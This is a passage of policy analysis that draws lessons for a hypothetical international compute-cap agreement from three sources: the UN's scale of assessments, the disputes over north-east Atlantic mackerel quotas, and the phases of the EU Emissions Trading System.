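Because the two periods overlap, 2020, 2021 and 2022 each have a weight of a quarter, while 2017, 2018 and 2019 each have a twelfth. The weighted average year is about 2020.25. Members will still be paying on that basis in 2027, when the data will be 6.75 years old on average. Three of those years come from the gap between the last year of data, 2022, and the first year of the scale, 2025. Averaging adds 1.75 years, and keeping the same shares for three years adds another two.

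How much this matters depends on what the formula measures. Suppose compute shares followed national income, with C's economy growing 5% a year and A's growing 2%. After 6.75 years, the ratio of C's economy to A's would be about 22% higher than the data implied. C might complain but could probably accept the error. In Plan A's example, where growth is much faster, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be off by a factor of 4.5.

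A formula that measured computing itself would do much worse. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so quotas for 2027 would depend almost entirely on data centres that existed before the boom it started. A country that opened its first large data centre in 2023 would get no credit for it until 2028.

A long lag would reduce the ratchet problem, because a government that bought chips mainly to enlarge its next quota might have to replace many of them before that quota took effect.

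### The argument over annual recalculation

In 1997 the Committee first considered recalculating the scale every year. Members would keep the same method for three years but replace the oldest year of data with a new one before the second and third years. In 2027 they would then pay based on data that is 4.75 years old on average. This is two years newer than without annual recalculation, but most of the delay would remain.

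Committee members who support annual updates argue that newer data would better reflect the position of countries hit by war, natural disaster or a pandemic. They say annual updates would also take account of corrections to earlier figures and spread a large increase over several years. Opponents reply that member states couldn't predict their bills, which would complicate national budgets. They add that the Assembly would have to approve a scale every year, peacekeeping bills might go out at different times, and other international organisations that use the UN scale would have to adjust.

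Newer data is also less reliable. In June 2024 only 104 members had submitted national accounts for 2022, and UN statisticians had to estimate income for 36 others, compared with only four for 2017. Countries often revise their first figures substantially, and the Committee found that revised data would sometimes have given shares significantly different from those already in force.

As a compromise, the Assembly's rules provide that a scale should stand for at least three years unless there have clearly been substantial changes in members' relative capacity to pay. A compute agreement could include a similar exception, but it would need to define "substantial", because any state that stood to gain from a revision would think the change was large enough.

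At its 2025 session, the Committee again left annual recalculation for further study, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. It planned to return to the whole method in June 2026. The technical work is no obstacle, since the annexes to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions, 85th session (2–20 June 2025)* (2025) include an updated scale for that year. A compute agreement could also publish updated shares each year without applying them until the next revision. This would give companies and governments some warning before a country's quota fell.

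### Large jumps and the scheme of limits

Some members' shares change sharply between scales even though the formula averages several years. In 2025 Viet Nam's share rose by 71% and Guyana's by 175%. Because the UN rounds percentages to three decimal places, any state's share at least doubles when it rises above the 0.001% floor, although the sums are tiny.

Low-income relief can also make a country's share jump. Suppose a country's income per head is 10% below the world average, so relief cuts its share by 8%. If its income per head then rises just above the average, it loses the relief and starts paying for other countries' relief at the 18% rate that applied to Japan. Its share rises by about 28%, on top of any increase from its larger economy. Before 1979 all members helped pay for the relief, which made the jump smaller but could leave a country slightly below the income threshold paying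 more towards relief than it received.

From 1986, the UN used a "scheme of limits" to restrict large increases and decreases in shares between scales. According to the Committee, the scheme was complicated and created distortions of its own, so the Assembly phased it out over the two scales before 2001. The Committee agreed in both 2024 and 2025 that no scheme of limits should return.

If a formula updates shares but a limit restricts how far each one can move, the new shares may not add up to 100%. Suppose states A, B and C have compute shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, an updated formula gives them 40%, 35% and 25%, and no share may move by more than three percentage points. A falls to 47%, B rises to 33% and C rises to 23%, for a total of 103%. Someone has to give up three points, and neither the formula nor the limit determines who. With 193 members, the extra rules needed to bring the total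 to 100% could easily matter more than the formula.

The members could instead move every share the same fraction of the way towards its target. Moving 30% of the way would give A 47%, B 31.5% and C 21.5%, which add up to 100%. But the largest gap would limit how fast every share could move, so B and C would have to wait longer to reach their targets because A had so far to fall.

### Who decides what goes into the formula?

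A formula removes some of the politics from dividing shares. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) reaffirms that setting the scale is the Assembly's "prerogative", but the shares it adopted for the four countries in the table match the Committee's calculation to the third decimal place. China's increase came to about $150 million a year at 2024 budget levels, and China would surely have asked for a smaller increase if members had bargained over it directly.

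Members bargain over the elements of the formula rather than the shares themselves. UN statisticians told the Committee that the base period affects the results more than any other element, and that no period is technically better than the rest. The current mix of three-year and six-year periods is a compromise from 2000 between members who wanted a shorter period and those who wanted a longer one.

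The income level below which countries get relief also greatly affects shares. Under the six-year calculation, relief shifts responsibility for about 8.5% of the budget from poorer countries to richer ones. If only countries below the World Bank's low-income line of $1,053 a head qualified, it would shift 0.131%. Critics on the Committee note that 106 of the 133 countries receiving relief are middle-income. Defenders answer that the current threshold, the world average, is fair and that many developing countries already face large increases. The UN's economists can't settle which threshold is fair by calculating the effect of each.

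Other disputes concern the data. One Committee member wanted to count the island of Mayotte with the Comoros instead of France, to add Kosovo to Serbia, and to use Russia's latest census. Another objected that the census included people in Crimea. The other members rejected the proposal, and too few people were present to hold a vote. A compute formula based on population or national income would run into the same territorial disputes, and one based on data centres could add new ones.

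The overall ceiling is the clearest case of bargaining. It began at 39.89% in 1946, fell to a third in 1954, and was 25% by 1974. The US Congress withheld dues in the 1990s, and a 1999 law, the Helms–Biden Act, made payment of much of the American debt conditional on a lower share. In December 2000 the Assembly cut the ceiling to 22%, though the US share of world income hadn't fallen to that level. Without the ceiling, the US would have paid about 30.5% in 2007–2009 and would pay 25.3% now. Other members cover the difference, roughly $100 million a year.

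The concession didn't permanently secure prompt payment. The US owed $1.5 billion at the end of September 2025, according to the United Nations. The United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* reports that total arrears reached a record $1.6 billion by the end of that year. A powerful state in a compute agreement could use the same tactic by exceeding its quota until the others changed the formula in its favour. The others would be under pressure to give way, since the agreement would be worth little to them if the largest holder of chips ignored it.

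Even so, UN members haven't changed the formula's main elements for nine scales, although many of them dislike some part of it. The Assembly adopted all nine scales between 22 and 24 December, days before they were due to start, so members evidently still use the time available to argue. But when they fail to agree on a better method, they put new data into the old formula, whereas at the IMF failure to agree leaves the old shares in place. The best argument for indexation is that shares can still change when members are deadlocked over the formula.

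The UN's success may be partly due to the small amounts at stake. Members' combined bill for the 2024 regular budget was about $3.2 billion, less than half the cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus. Governments will tolerate a formula they consider unfair when it changes their bill by a few million dollars, but they may be less patient with one that limits how many data centres they can run.

### Why states would shade their figures the other way

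The UN has shown that a formula can raise a rising power's dues, but getting established powers to accept smaller compute quotas from a formula would be much harder. When China's share of the UN budget rises by 4.75 points, the other members together pay 4.75 points less, so China has the strongest reason to object. If China's share of a compute cap rose by the same amount, the other countries would lose compute and have reason to object.

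The same reversal would apply to how countries want their income measured. In 2024, Iran asked the Committee to convert its income at the UN's operational exchange rate, which gave a lower dollar figure than the alternatives. The Committee chose an inflation-adjusted rate instead. If a higher national income brought a larger compute quota, Iran would have good reason to ask for whichever rate gave the highest figure.

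Fast-growing countries benefit from a long base period at the UN, because old data keeps their bills down. Under a compute agreement, they would want the shortest possible period to raise their quotas. Missing data would also need different treatment. A UN member gains if statisticians underestimate its income. A compute agreement could deliberately use low estimates for states that failed to report, which would give them a reason to send in their figures.

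The UN's relief measures, which lower poorer countries' dues, would also lower their compute quotas if negotiators copied them. India would get about 1.1% of the cap despite having 3.2% of world income, and Bangladesh would get 0.01% instead of 0.46%. To help poorer countries, a compute formula would have to increase their shares. The US, which pushed for a lower ceiling on its dues, would presumably oppose any ceiling on its compute.

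If one set of national income figures determined both UN dues and compute quotas, a government that inflated its income to get more compute would also raise its dues, but by far too little to deter it. Suppose a country with no relief on its dues inflated its share of world income from 1% to 1.1%. Its dues to the regular budget would rise by roughly $3 million a year. Under a cap of 15 million H100-equivalents, its quota would rise by 15,000, so each extra chip would cost it about $200 a year. To discourage false figures, members would have to charge much more for quotas or audit the data themselves.

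## Why can fishing states revise the total catch more easily than their shares?

The UN changes its members' shares by putting new data into an old formula. The countries that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic have no such formula. They revise the total catch every year on scientific advice, but they have never all agreed on how to divide it since the fish spread into new waters in about 2007. In October 2026 they agreed on the total for 2027 in three days but again postponed the decision on how to divide it.

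### A total from science, shares from a fixed key

Fisheries managers call the yearly total the total allowable catch, or TAC, and it does the job of a cap. Governments ask the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, how much they can safely catch. ICES estimates the size of the stock from surveys, tagged fish and past catches. One of its standard rules then reduces fishing when the stock is small:

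*F* = *F*<sub>target</sub> × *S* / *B*

*F* measures how fast fishing removes fish, *S* is the weight of spawning adults, and *B* is the spawning weight below which *F* should be reduced. For mackerel, ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) gives a target *F* of 0.191, an *S* of 2.74 million tonnes and a *B* of 4.12 million tonnes. Because *S* is below *B*, *F* falls to 0.127, which meant a catch of 299,010 tonnes in 2026.

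Scientists can at least estimate how large the total catch should be, though governments can ignore their advice. If members' shares are settled, cutting the total also treats them alike, because every quota falls by the same percentage.

Since 1983 the EU has divided each stock that it manages alone among its members by fixed percentages, a principle it calls relative stability. For 2027 the European Commission proposed catching 15% less sole in the Bay of Biscay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*. Ministers argue over such proposals each December and choose a total, but the fixed percentages then determine each country's quota.

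### Three grounds for a share

The EU based each country's percentage share mainly on what that country caught between 1973 and 1978. Claims based on past catches are the easiest to document, and they favour whoever fished a stock first. Dividing a compute cap according to existing data centres would likewise favour the countries that built them first.

A second claim to a share rests on where the fish live. Coastal states control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and many argue that a country's share should match the part of the stock in its waters, which negotiators call zonal attachment. Scientists can estimate that part, but mackerel spawn, feed and winter in different places, so the estimate depends on how much weight each season gets. The fish may also be somewhere else ten years later.

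Other countries point to their economic dependence on fishing. Fish make up most of the Faroe Islands' goods exports, so losing a tonne of mackerel hurts the Faroes more than it hurts Germany. The EU's percentages also partly account for dependence. Under the Hague preferences, Ireland can claim extra fish when certain quotas fall very low.

Relative stability survived for decades with little change, but the UK long complained that its percentages were too small for the amount of fish in its waters. Leaving the EU let it renegotiate its shares. In the trade agreement of December 2020, the EU gave up a quarter, by value, of what its fleets caught in British waters, in steps that ended in 2026. The UK could threaten to close its waters, and the EU to restrict access to its market.

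After Brexit, the remaining members kept the same percentages among themselves but applied them to smaller EU quotas. Countries that relied on the stocks with the biggest transfers to the UK therefore lost most. In RTÉ's *€32m mackerel agreement secured at EU council*, an Irish skipper blames "massive losses" on the Brexit deal and on the blocking of Ireland's Hague preferences in December 2025. Fixed percentages can spare members a yearly argument for 40 years, but the country with the strongest grievance can still respond by leaving, although fish were only one of many reasons for Brexit.

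### How mackerel outgrew the old shares

Until the mid-2000s, the EU, Norway and the Faroes divided most of the mackerel catch. Then the fish began spending summers further north and west. According to ICES, Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005, 36,706 in 2007 and 112,286 in 2008. It had no share in the existing arrangement, so it set its own quota.

The Faroes left the arrangement because they thought their share was too small, and their mackerel catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. The older mackerel nations didn't catch less to make room for them. Norway's catch nearly doubled between 2009 and 2010, and Britain's was higher in 2011 than in 2009.

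ICES publishes the sum of the quotas that countries declared each year, including any they carried over. The table compares this sum with the scientific advice. Where ICES advised a range, the table uses the top of it.

| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas (tonnes) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572,000 | 885,000 | 55% |
| 2014 | 1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 38% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 81% |
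| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 49% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 32% |

Fishnews' *Лимиты путассу и сельди в Атлантике пока не поделили*, an article in the Russian trade press, notes that the coastal states repeatedly agreed during these years to follow ICES's advice on the total. Their success with the total is much less impressive given that a government sacrifices nothing by agreeing to a low total if it can then set its own quota as a large percentage of it.

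In 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroes signed a partial deal on mackerel that set aside 15.6% of the total catch for Iceland, Greenland and Russia. This new entrant reserve was too small from the start, because those three caught 26% of all the mackerel landed that year.

The deal lapsed after 2020, when the UK needed a share of its own. Norway then increased its catch from 211,672 tonnes in 2020 to 294,086 in 2022, which was 37% of the total that ICES had advised for all countries, and the Faroes increased theirs from 69,064 tonnes in 2020 to 175,832 in 2023. In June 2024 the two countries reached a new agreement with the UK (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024). The EU, Iceland and Greenland did not join.

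ICES calculates that mackerel catches have exceeded its advice by 39% on average since 2010. The spawning stock fell from nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014 to under 3 million in 2025, according to The Peninsula's *EU ups mackerel quotas to match UK despite overfishing concerns* (2026). ICES also found that few young fish had been joining the stock, so overfishing may not fully explain the decline.

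### The four-party deal of December 2025

Iceland joined the Faroe Islands, Norway and the United Kingdom on 15 December 2025. The *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations between the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom* (2025) sets the total catch for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes and gives each party two figures, the second of which includes quota that the four exchanged among themselves.

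| Party | Coastal state share | Share after exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% |
| UK | 25.36% | 30.55% |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% |
| Total | 79.45% | 79.45% |

The UK gained more than five points from the exchanges, probably in return for letting the others fish in its waters. It negotiated access with Norway at the same time, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. Because the four could trade access as well as fish, a country could accept a smaller share in exchange for something else. States dividing compute could similarly trade cloud services, chip supplies or inspection rights.

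A footnote protects the UK's separate claim to 27.83% under its trade agreement with the EU. Wording like this lets a government accept a number for now without conceding that it is right. The arrangement runs through 2028 and then continues, but any party can leave with 12 months' notice.

The four also asked ICES to test a long-term rule for the total catch. The total could fall by at most 20% or rise by at most 25% from one year to the next, unless the stock was at or below the trigger. A compute cap could have a similar limit on yearly changes, with an exception for dangerous years.

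### One body of science, two totals

ICES's headline advice for 2026 was a catch of 174,357 tonnes. The four chose 299,010 tonnes, which was 71% higher but was the figure the sliding rule gave in the same ICES document. ICES had recommended a deeper cut because the stock was below about 3.07 million tonnes, the level under which it might fail to replace itself. The lower catch gave the stock an even chance of being back above that level in 2027.

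WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reports that the Faroese government described the higher total catch as following an ICES principle. The claim had some basis, but the principle the government chose allowed more fishing than ICES advised. ICES estimated that the higher catch raised the probability that the stock would still be too small in 2027 from 50% to 57%. Even with no fishing, the probability was 39%.

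The EU had proposed the lower figure for everyone in November 2025. Most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters, opposed it, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). In December, EU ministers still followed the headline advice and cut the EU's mackerel quotas by 70%, while the four cut theirs by 48%.

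That restraint lasted about three months. Talks among all the coastal states failed on 5 and 6 March 2026, and on 30 March the EU changed its own cut to 48%, which gave Ireland another 8,000 tonnes. Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* notes that ministers adopted the change without debate. French fishermen had complained that the other four could overfish and then sell the catch in the EU. A party that accepts a tighter limit than its competitors loses income and cannot save the stock alone. A state that capped its compute below its rivals' would be in a similar position.

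### Claims that add up to 130%

World Fishing quotes Mairi Gougeon, then Scotland's fisheries minister, as saying that the deal limited the coastal states' claims to around 107.5% of the total, compared with almost 118% without it. The four hold 79.45%, so the EU and Greenland must account for the other 28%.

Russia isn't a coastal state for mackerel, so its claim comes on top. It set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, or 22.5% of the total. The claims therefore add up to about 130%:

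79.45 + 28.05 + 22.5 = 130

That implies quotas that add up to about 389,000 tonnes. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) gives a similar figure for the expected 2026 catch, around 400,000 tonnes. Everyone, including the EU, adopted a total of 299,010 tonnes.

Governments can describe the same quota claim as a large increase or as a cut by choosing different baselines. The European Commission said Russia's share was almost five times what it had been in 2004. ICES's catch figures suggest a smaller increase, since Russian boats caught 49,489 tonnes in 2004, about 7.5% of that year's mackerel catch. The quota Russia claimed for 2026 was below its 2024 catch of 84,526 tonnes, though it was a larger percentage of a much smaller total.

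### How the others limited Russia

In June 2026 the other NEAFC members voted to limit Russia to 1,495 tonnes of mackerel in international waters. Their vessels may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the limit or take on fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the limit allows. The measures took effect on 28 August despite Russia's objection, and The Brussels Times reports that the EU had already turned vessels away during the summer.

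The limit is 0.5% of the total. About 90% of Russia's mackerel has come from international waters in the past, so complying would end almost all of that fishing. NEAFC can't force Russia to comply. Its members can only deny Russian boats their ports and fuel, which delays the boats and raises their expenses. The nearest equivalent for compute would be refusing to sell or repair chips, which would work only against a state that couldn't make its own.

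The members aren't fully united, either. Local.fo reports that the Faroes will keep holding yearly fisheries talks with Russia, and they recently transferred 8,080 tonnes of mackerel quota to it, more than five times the NEAFC limit. Russia rejects the blame for overfishing. Kirill Kolonchin, who leads its delegation, attributes the excess to the competing claims of all the fishing states and objects to NEAFC being used for political pressure, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК обсудит стратегии на 2027 год*. The table of declared quotas gives some support to his explanation of the excess.

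### The autumn 2026 talks

On 30 September 2026 ICES advised a mackerel catch of up to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, about twice its advice for 2026. All six coastal parties accepted that total at talks in London on 20 to 22 October. Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* reports that they didn't agree on shares and promised to resume negotiations at the first opportunity. Talks on blue whiting and herring had ended the same way a week earlier.

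Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports that NEAFC adopted the same mackerel total in November by majority vote. Russia voted against the decision, which raised its limit to 1,765 tonnes, again 0.5% of the total.

A year earlier, when the advice required a cut of 70%, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes had set a total above the advice, and the EU had followed it for only about three months. All six parties followed the advice in October 2026, when it allowed 18% more than the 2026 total, although they will still have to catch less because the new total is 11% below the expected catch for 2026. So fishing states can agree quickly on a higher total. There is much less evidence that they can agree on a lower one, and a compute agreement might need to lower its cap often as algorithms improve.

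The recovery is weak evidence that the four were right to set a higher total for 2026, although Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said it "vindicates" that total (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). They took a risk, and the stock turned out bigger than expected. ICES now puts the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, but a year earlier it had forecast only 2.78 million for 2026 even with no fishing, so the improvement is larger than any choice of total could have produced.

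### Did overfishing earn anyone a larger share?

Europêche, the EU fishing industry's association, argues in Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* that the four-party mackerel deal rewards countries for years of inflated quotas. The deal gives its parties 79.45% of the total catch, leaving too little for the EU's claim, which rests on its catch history and economic interests. The European Commission says in *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026) that the EU is the only party to have kept its share stable.

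The four say the deal reduced overfishing. In Baird Maritime's *Scottish fishermen call for comprehensive agreement on mackerel*, Gatt estimates that the deal cut claims on the stock by nine percentage points, and says the four could hardly have agreed on a total catch as low as 299,010 tonnes without it. A Shetland representative adds that the UK gave up a significant part of the share its waters would justify.

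Both accounts fit the figures. Norway's share has risen from 22.5% under the 2014 deal to 28.24%, and Iceland, which had only a claim on the reserve, now has 12.5%. But Norway's catch in 2024 equalled about a third of the advised total, so it accepted a smaller share than it had been taking. Gougeon's percentages imply that the deal on shares saves roughly 31,000 tonnes in 2026, assuming the total would have been the same without it.

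Migration complicates the EU's case. Mackerel did move into Icelandic waters, and shares set in the 1970s would have given Iceland almost nothing however many fish arrived. Some of Iceland's gain therefore corrects an outdated share, and some probably rewards it for fishing without an agreed one. Nobody can say how much of each, because Iceland used the same catches to show that the fish had arrived and to put pressure on the other states. If the older members had offered it a reasonable share in 2008, they would have had a much better case against whatever it took beyond that.

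The same thing could happen with compute. Suppose C has a quota of 20 units and builds up to 35 while talks are deadlocked. It then settles for 27 and describes the eight units it gives up as a concession, although it ends up seven above its old quota. This is a worse form of the ratchet problem, because C gains by breaking the limit. Members could agree at the start that compute held above a state's quota will never count towards a later share. The four-party deal has a similar but smaller rule, under which a country may overfish its quota by up to 10% but loses the same amount the following year. Members could defend a ban on counting excess compute more easily if they also gave C a lawful way to ask for a larger quota.

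### Fish regrow and chips don't

A country that overfishes reduces what it can catch later, so even Norway and Iceland had a reason to want a lower total. Exceeding a compute quota does a country no similar damage. It can use the extra machines for years, and having them makes it better able to leave the agreement.

Mackerel stocks also recover when fishing eases, and the total catch can double in a good year, so negotiators can give a newcomer more without taking anything from the others. A compute cap rises only if the members decide that more AI is safe. Allocating compute shares by location would also encourage every member to build data centres, because governments and companies choose where to put them, whereas no government decided where the mackerel would go.

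## What did the EU learn from resetting emissions allowances in phases?

The mackerel states can't agree on their shares because each has to accept its own loss. Members of the EU's carbon market once had national quotas too, but replaced them with a single cap. The market, called the Emissions Trading System (ETS), began in 2005 and limits greenhouse gases from power stations, factories and, more recently, aircraft and ships. Each allowance lets a company emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Every year, companies must hand in enough allowances to cover their emissions, and those that run short can buy more from companies with some to spare.

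The EU resets the system in phases, which have grown from three years to ten.

| Phase | Who set the cap | How free allowances were divided | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | National governments, with the Commission's approval | Mostly by past emissions | Unused allowances expired |
| 2008–2012 | National governments, after the Commission cut most of their plans | Mostly by past emissions | A surplus passed into the next phase |
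| 2013–2020 | EU law, with a cut of 1.74% a year | By performance benchmarks | The EU delayed auctions, then created a reserve to absorb the surplus |
| 2021–2030 | EU law, with a cut of 2.2% a year, later 4.3% and 4.4% | By updated benchmarks and recent output | The EU tightened the cap in 2023 and reopened the rules in 2026 |

### Caps based on estimates

In phase 1 each government drew up a plan that set its own total of allowances and divided them among its plants. Few plants had reliable emissions records, so governments relied on estimates. *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (Graichen and Graichen, 2007) describes strong pressure from business associations for generous plans. The Commission accepted the last plan in June 2005, nearly six months after the phase began.

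Governments also had a financial reason to issue too many allowances, because their companies could sell the surplus anywhere in the EU. The first verified emissions figures came out in May 2006. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, compare them with the allowances that plants had received.

| | Allowances for 2005 (millions) | Emissions in 2005 (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortage |
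|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4.2% |
| UK | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7% |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6.3% |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +12.7% |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51.1% |
| All 23 countries with data | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +3.9% |

British companies were 36.4 million allowances short, which would have cost them about €730 million at €20 each.

A surplus doesn't prove that a government issued too many allowances. Companies may have cut their emissions to sell the spare allowances, or had an unusual year. Heavy rain in 2005 let Nordic hydroelectric plants produce more power, so Danish and Finnish power stations burned less fuel and had allowances left over. The next year was dry, and the same power stations ran short. Lithuania's surplus is harder to explain in these ways, since only three of its plants needed more allowances than they received.

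Members of a compute agreement could avoid much of this by counting chips for a year or two before setting the cap. Because of the ratchet problem, though, they should base national shares on an earlier date, even if the data for that date are worse.

### Why an allowance fell to ten cents

The price of an allowance fell from €29.20 on 24 April 2006 to €13.35 four days later, as several countries announced lower emissions than traders had expected. After a warm winter it dropped below €1. By September 2007 an allowance cost about 10 cents, while one for delivery in December 2008 cost about €20, according to Ifri's *Which Lessons Have We Learned from the 2005-2007 Trial Phase* (2007).

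The two prices differed so much because companies couldn't carry phase 1 allowances into phase 2. Near the end of the phase, an allowance was useful only if the whole market ran short. A company without enough allowances had to pay a €40 fine for each missing tonne and still hand in an allowance from the next phase, worth about €20. Ignoring interest and risk, the price should therefore have been

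*price* = *p* × (€40 + €20),

where *p* is the probability of a shortage. A price of 10 cents implies a probability of about one in 600.

From phase 2 onwards, the EU let companies carry unused allowances into the next phase, which kept the price above zero but also let mistakes in one phase affect the next. The 2008 recession cut emissions much further than the EU had expected, and companies entered phase 3 with a surplus of around two billion allowances, roughly a year's supply. The price fell below €5 in 2013. Countries faced the same question of what to carry over after a reset with surplus units under the Kyoto Protocol.

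Carrying quota forward would be riskier for compute than for emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does similar damage whether a company emits it this year or in five years, but a state that had saved up its compute quota could use it for one very large project. Suppose the members limited the FLOP each state could perform in a year, and B used half its quota for four years. In the fifth year, B could use three years' worth of quota if it had enough chips.

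Under a hardware quota, if C has filled only 12 of its 20 units when the members reset the shares, it may lose the other eight. If it expects to lose them, it has a reason to fill them with chips it doesn't need. Before the first phase starts, while nobody knows who will have a surplus, the members should decide whether a member keeps its unfilled units after a reset.

### From 27 national plans to one cap

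Most governments failed to write tighter plans for phase 2, even though verified data was available. Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006) calculated that the proposed caps had a 15% chance of exceeding emissions even if allowances cost nothing. That rose to 50% if companies also brought in 100 million international credits a year, which they could earn by paying for emissions cuts abroad.

The Commission then cut the proposed caps by 10.5% on average. It accepted four countries' plans unchanged and cut the three Baltic states' caps by about half. Six countries, including Poland and the Czech Republic, challenged their cuts in court, arguing that the lower caps would hold back their economies. In 2009 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions on Poland and Estonia because the Commission had exceeded its powers by imposing its own calculations.

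In 2013 a single cap replaced the national ones. It falls each year by a "linear reduction factor", a percentage of the average annual cap in phase 2, so the number of allowances removed stays the same until lawmakers change the percentage. As the cap shrinks, that fixed number becomes a larger share of it. A compute cap of 100 units that fell by five units a year would reach zero after 20 years, while one that fell by 5% of the previous year's cap would still be about 36 units.

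The single cap ended the yearly limit on each country's emissions from these industries. Polish power stations can emit any amount if they buy enough allowances to cover it, so governments now argue about money instead. EU law divides 90% of the allowances that governments auction according to each country's emissions in 2005, or its average for 2005–2007 if that was higher, and gives the other 10% to poorer members. The EU has revised almost everything else in the system, but it still divides this income using a baseline that is about 20 years old.

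Rival powers would find it much harder to treat compute quotas as a matter of money, because if one could buy most of the permits, it would have the chips while the other had only the income from selling them.

### Paying for efficiency instead of past pollution

Under the early plans, a plant that had emitted more usually received more free allowances. Since 2013 the EU has used benchmarks, which Industriemagazin's *EU-Emissionshandel* (2026) defines as the average emissions of the most efficient 10% of installations making a product. For an industry that qualifies for full support, the basic calculation is

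*free allowances* = *benchmark* × *past output*.

If the benchmark for a product is 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, two plants that each make a million tonnes a year both receive 700,000 allowances. If one of them emits 0.9 tonnes per tonne of product, it has to buy another 200,000, whereas a rule based on past emissions would have given it 900,000. Power companies, which can usually pass the cost on to customers, generally have to buy all their allowances.

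The EU updates the benchmarks without passing a new law. The Commission drafts them and officials from the member states scrutinise them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU emissions trading benchmark overhaul may shield industry from cost surge*. One technical choice in the update for 2026–2030, to keep plants' electricity use in 14 of the benchmarks, was worth about €4 billion to industry.

Benchmarks would be difficult to apply to compute because AI services, unlike cement, have no standard unit of output. A state that used more compute than another to answer the same number of medical questions might be wasteful, or it might be giving better answers.

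### A reserve with trigger levels

In 2019 the EU began to correct the surplus of allowances automatically. When companies hold too many, the Market Stability Reserve takes in some that governments would otherwise have auctioned, and when they hold too few, it releases some. Each year the Commission calculates the total in circulation, and the rules determine how many allowances the reserve takes in or releases. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) describes the changes the Commission wants from 2028.

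| Allowances in circulation | Current rule | Proposed rule for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold (1,096 million now, 947 million proposed) | Take in 24% of the total | Take in 12% of the total |
| From 833 million to the upper threshold | Take in the excess over 833 million | The same |
| From 400 to 833 million | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| From 300 to 400 million | Release 100 million | Release enough to reach 400 million |
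| Below 300 million | Release 100 million | Release 100 million |

The second row prevents a sudden jump. Under an earlier version of the rules, a total of 832 million triggered nothing, but 834 million triggered the removal of 24%, or about 200 million. Now the amount rises gradually from zero. The upper threshold *T* is the point where taking the full rate *r* would leave exactly 833 million:

*T* = 833 / (1 − *r*).

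A rate of 24% gives a trigger level of 1,096 million allowances, and a rate of 12% gives 947 million. The proposal would also lower all the trigger levels by 4% a year from 2029, so that they shrink with the cap.

Withdrawing surplus allowances would suit a compute cap, because it tightens the limit when few members are using their full quotas. The release rule seems much less suitable, because it would allow more compute when demand was highest, which might be when AI was advancing fastest.

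The reserve adjusts supply without negotiation, but politicians have repeatedly changed its rules. They doubled the intake rate from 12% to 24% in 2018 and extended the higher rate in 2023. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above a limit, a total of 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending the cancellations. Governments and the European Parliament agreed in October to keep them but raise the limit from 400 million to 700 million, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* reports. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November, but the Council still had to adopt it formally.

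So an automatic rule didn't end the bargaining, but it kept working while lawmakers argued about its settings.

### When a plant makes more or less

During phase 1, the Commission opposed changing a plant's allowances once the phase had started. It approved Greece's plan only after Greece promised to drop a rule allowing such changes, according to Mondo Visione. Ellerman and Buchner explain that a company has less reason to cut its emissions if it loses allowances whenever it turns out to need fewer.

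The present system mostly avoids this by adjusting free allowances when output changes, not when emissions do. If a plant's average output over two years differs by more than 15% from the level used to set its allocation, its free allowances change in proportion. The plant in the earlier example would go from 700,000 allowances to 840,000 if it raised output by 20%, but would get no more if it raised output by 10%. A plant that makes the same amount with lower emissions loses no allowances until the next benchmark update.

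The margin saves officials from recalculating thousands of allocations every year, but companies can adjust their output to take advantage of it. Phase 3 had a cruder rule, under which a plant that fell below half its past output lost half its free allowances. Frédéric Branger and other economists found that some cement makers had raised output at certain plants in 2012 to avoid losing free allowances.

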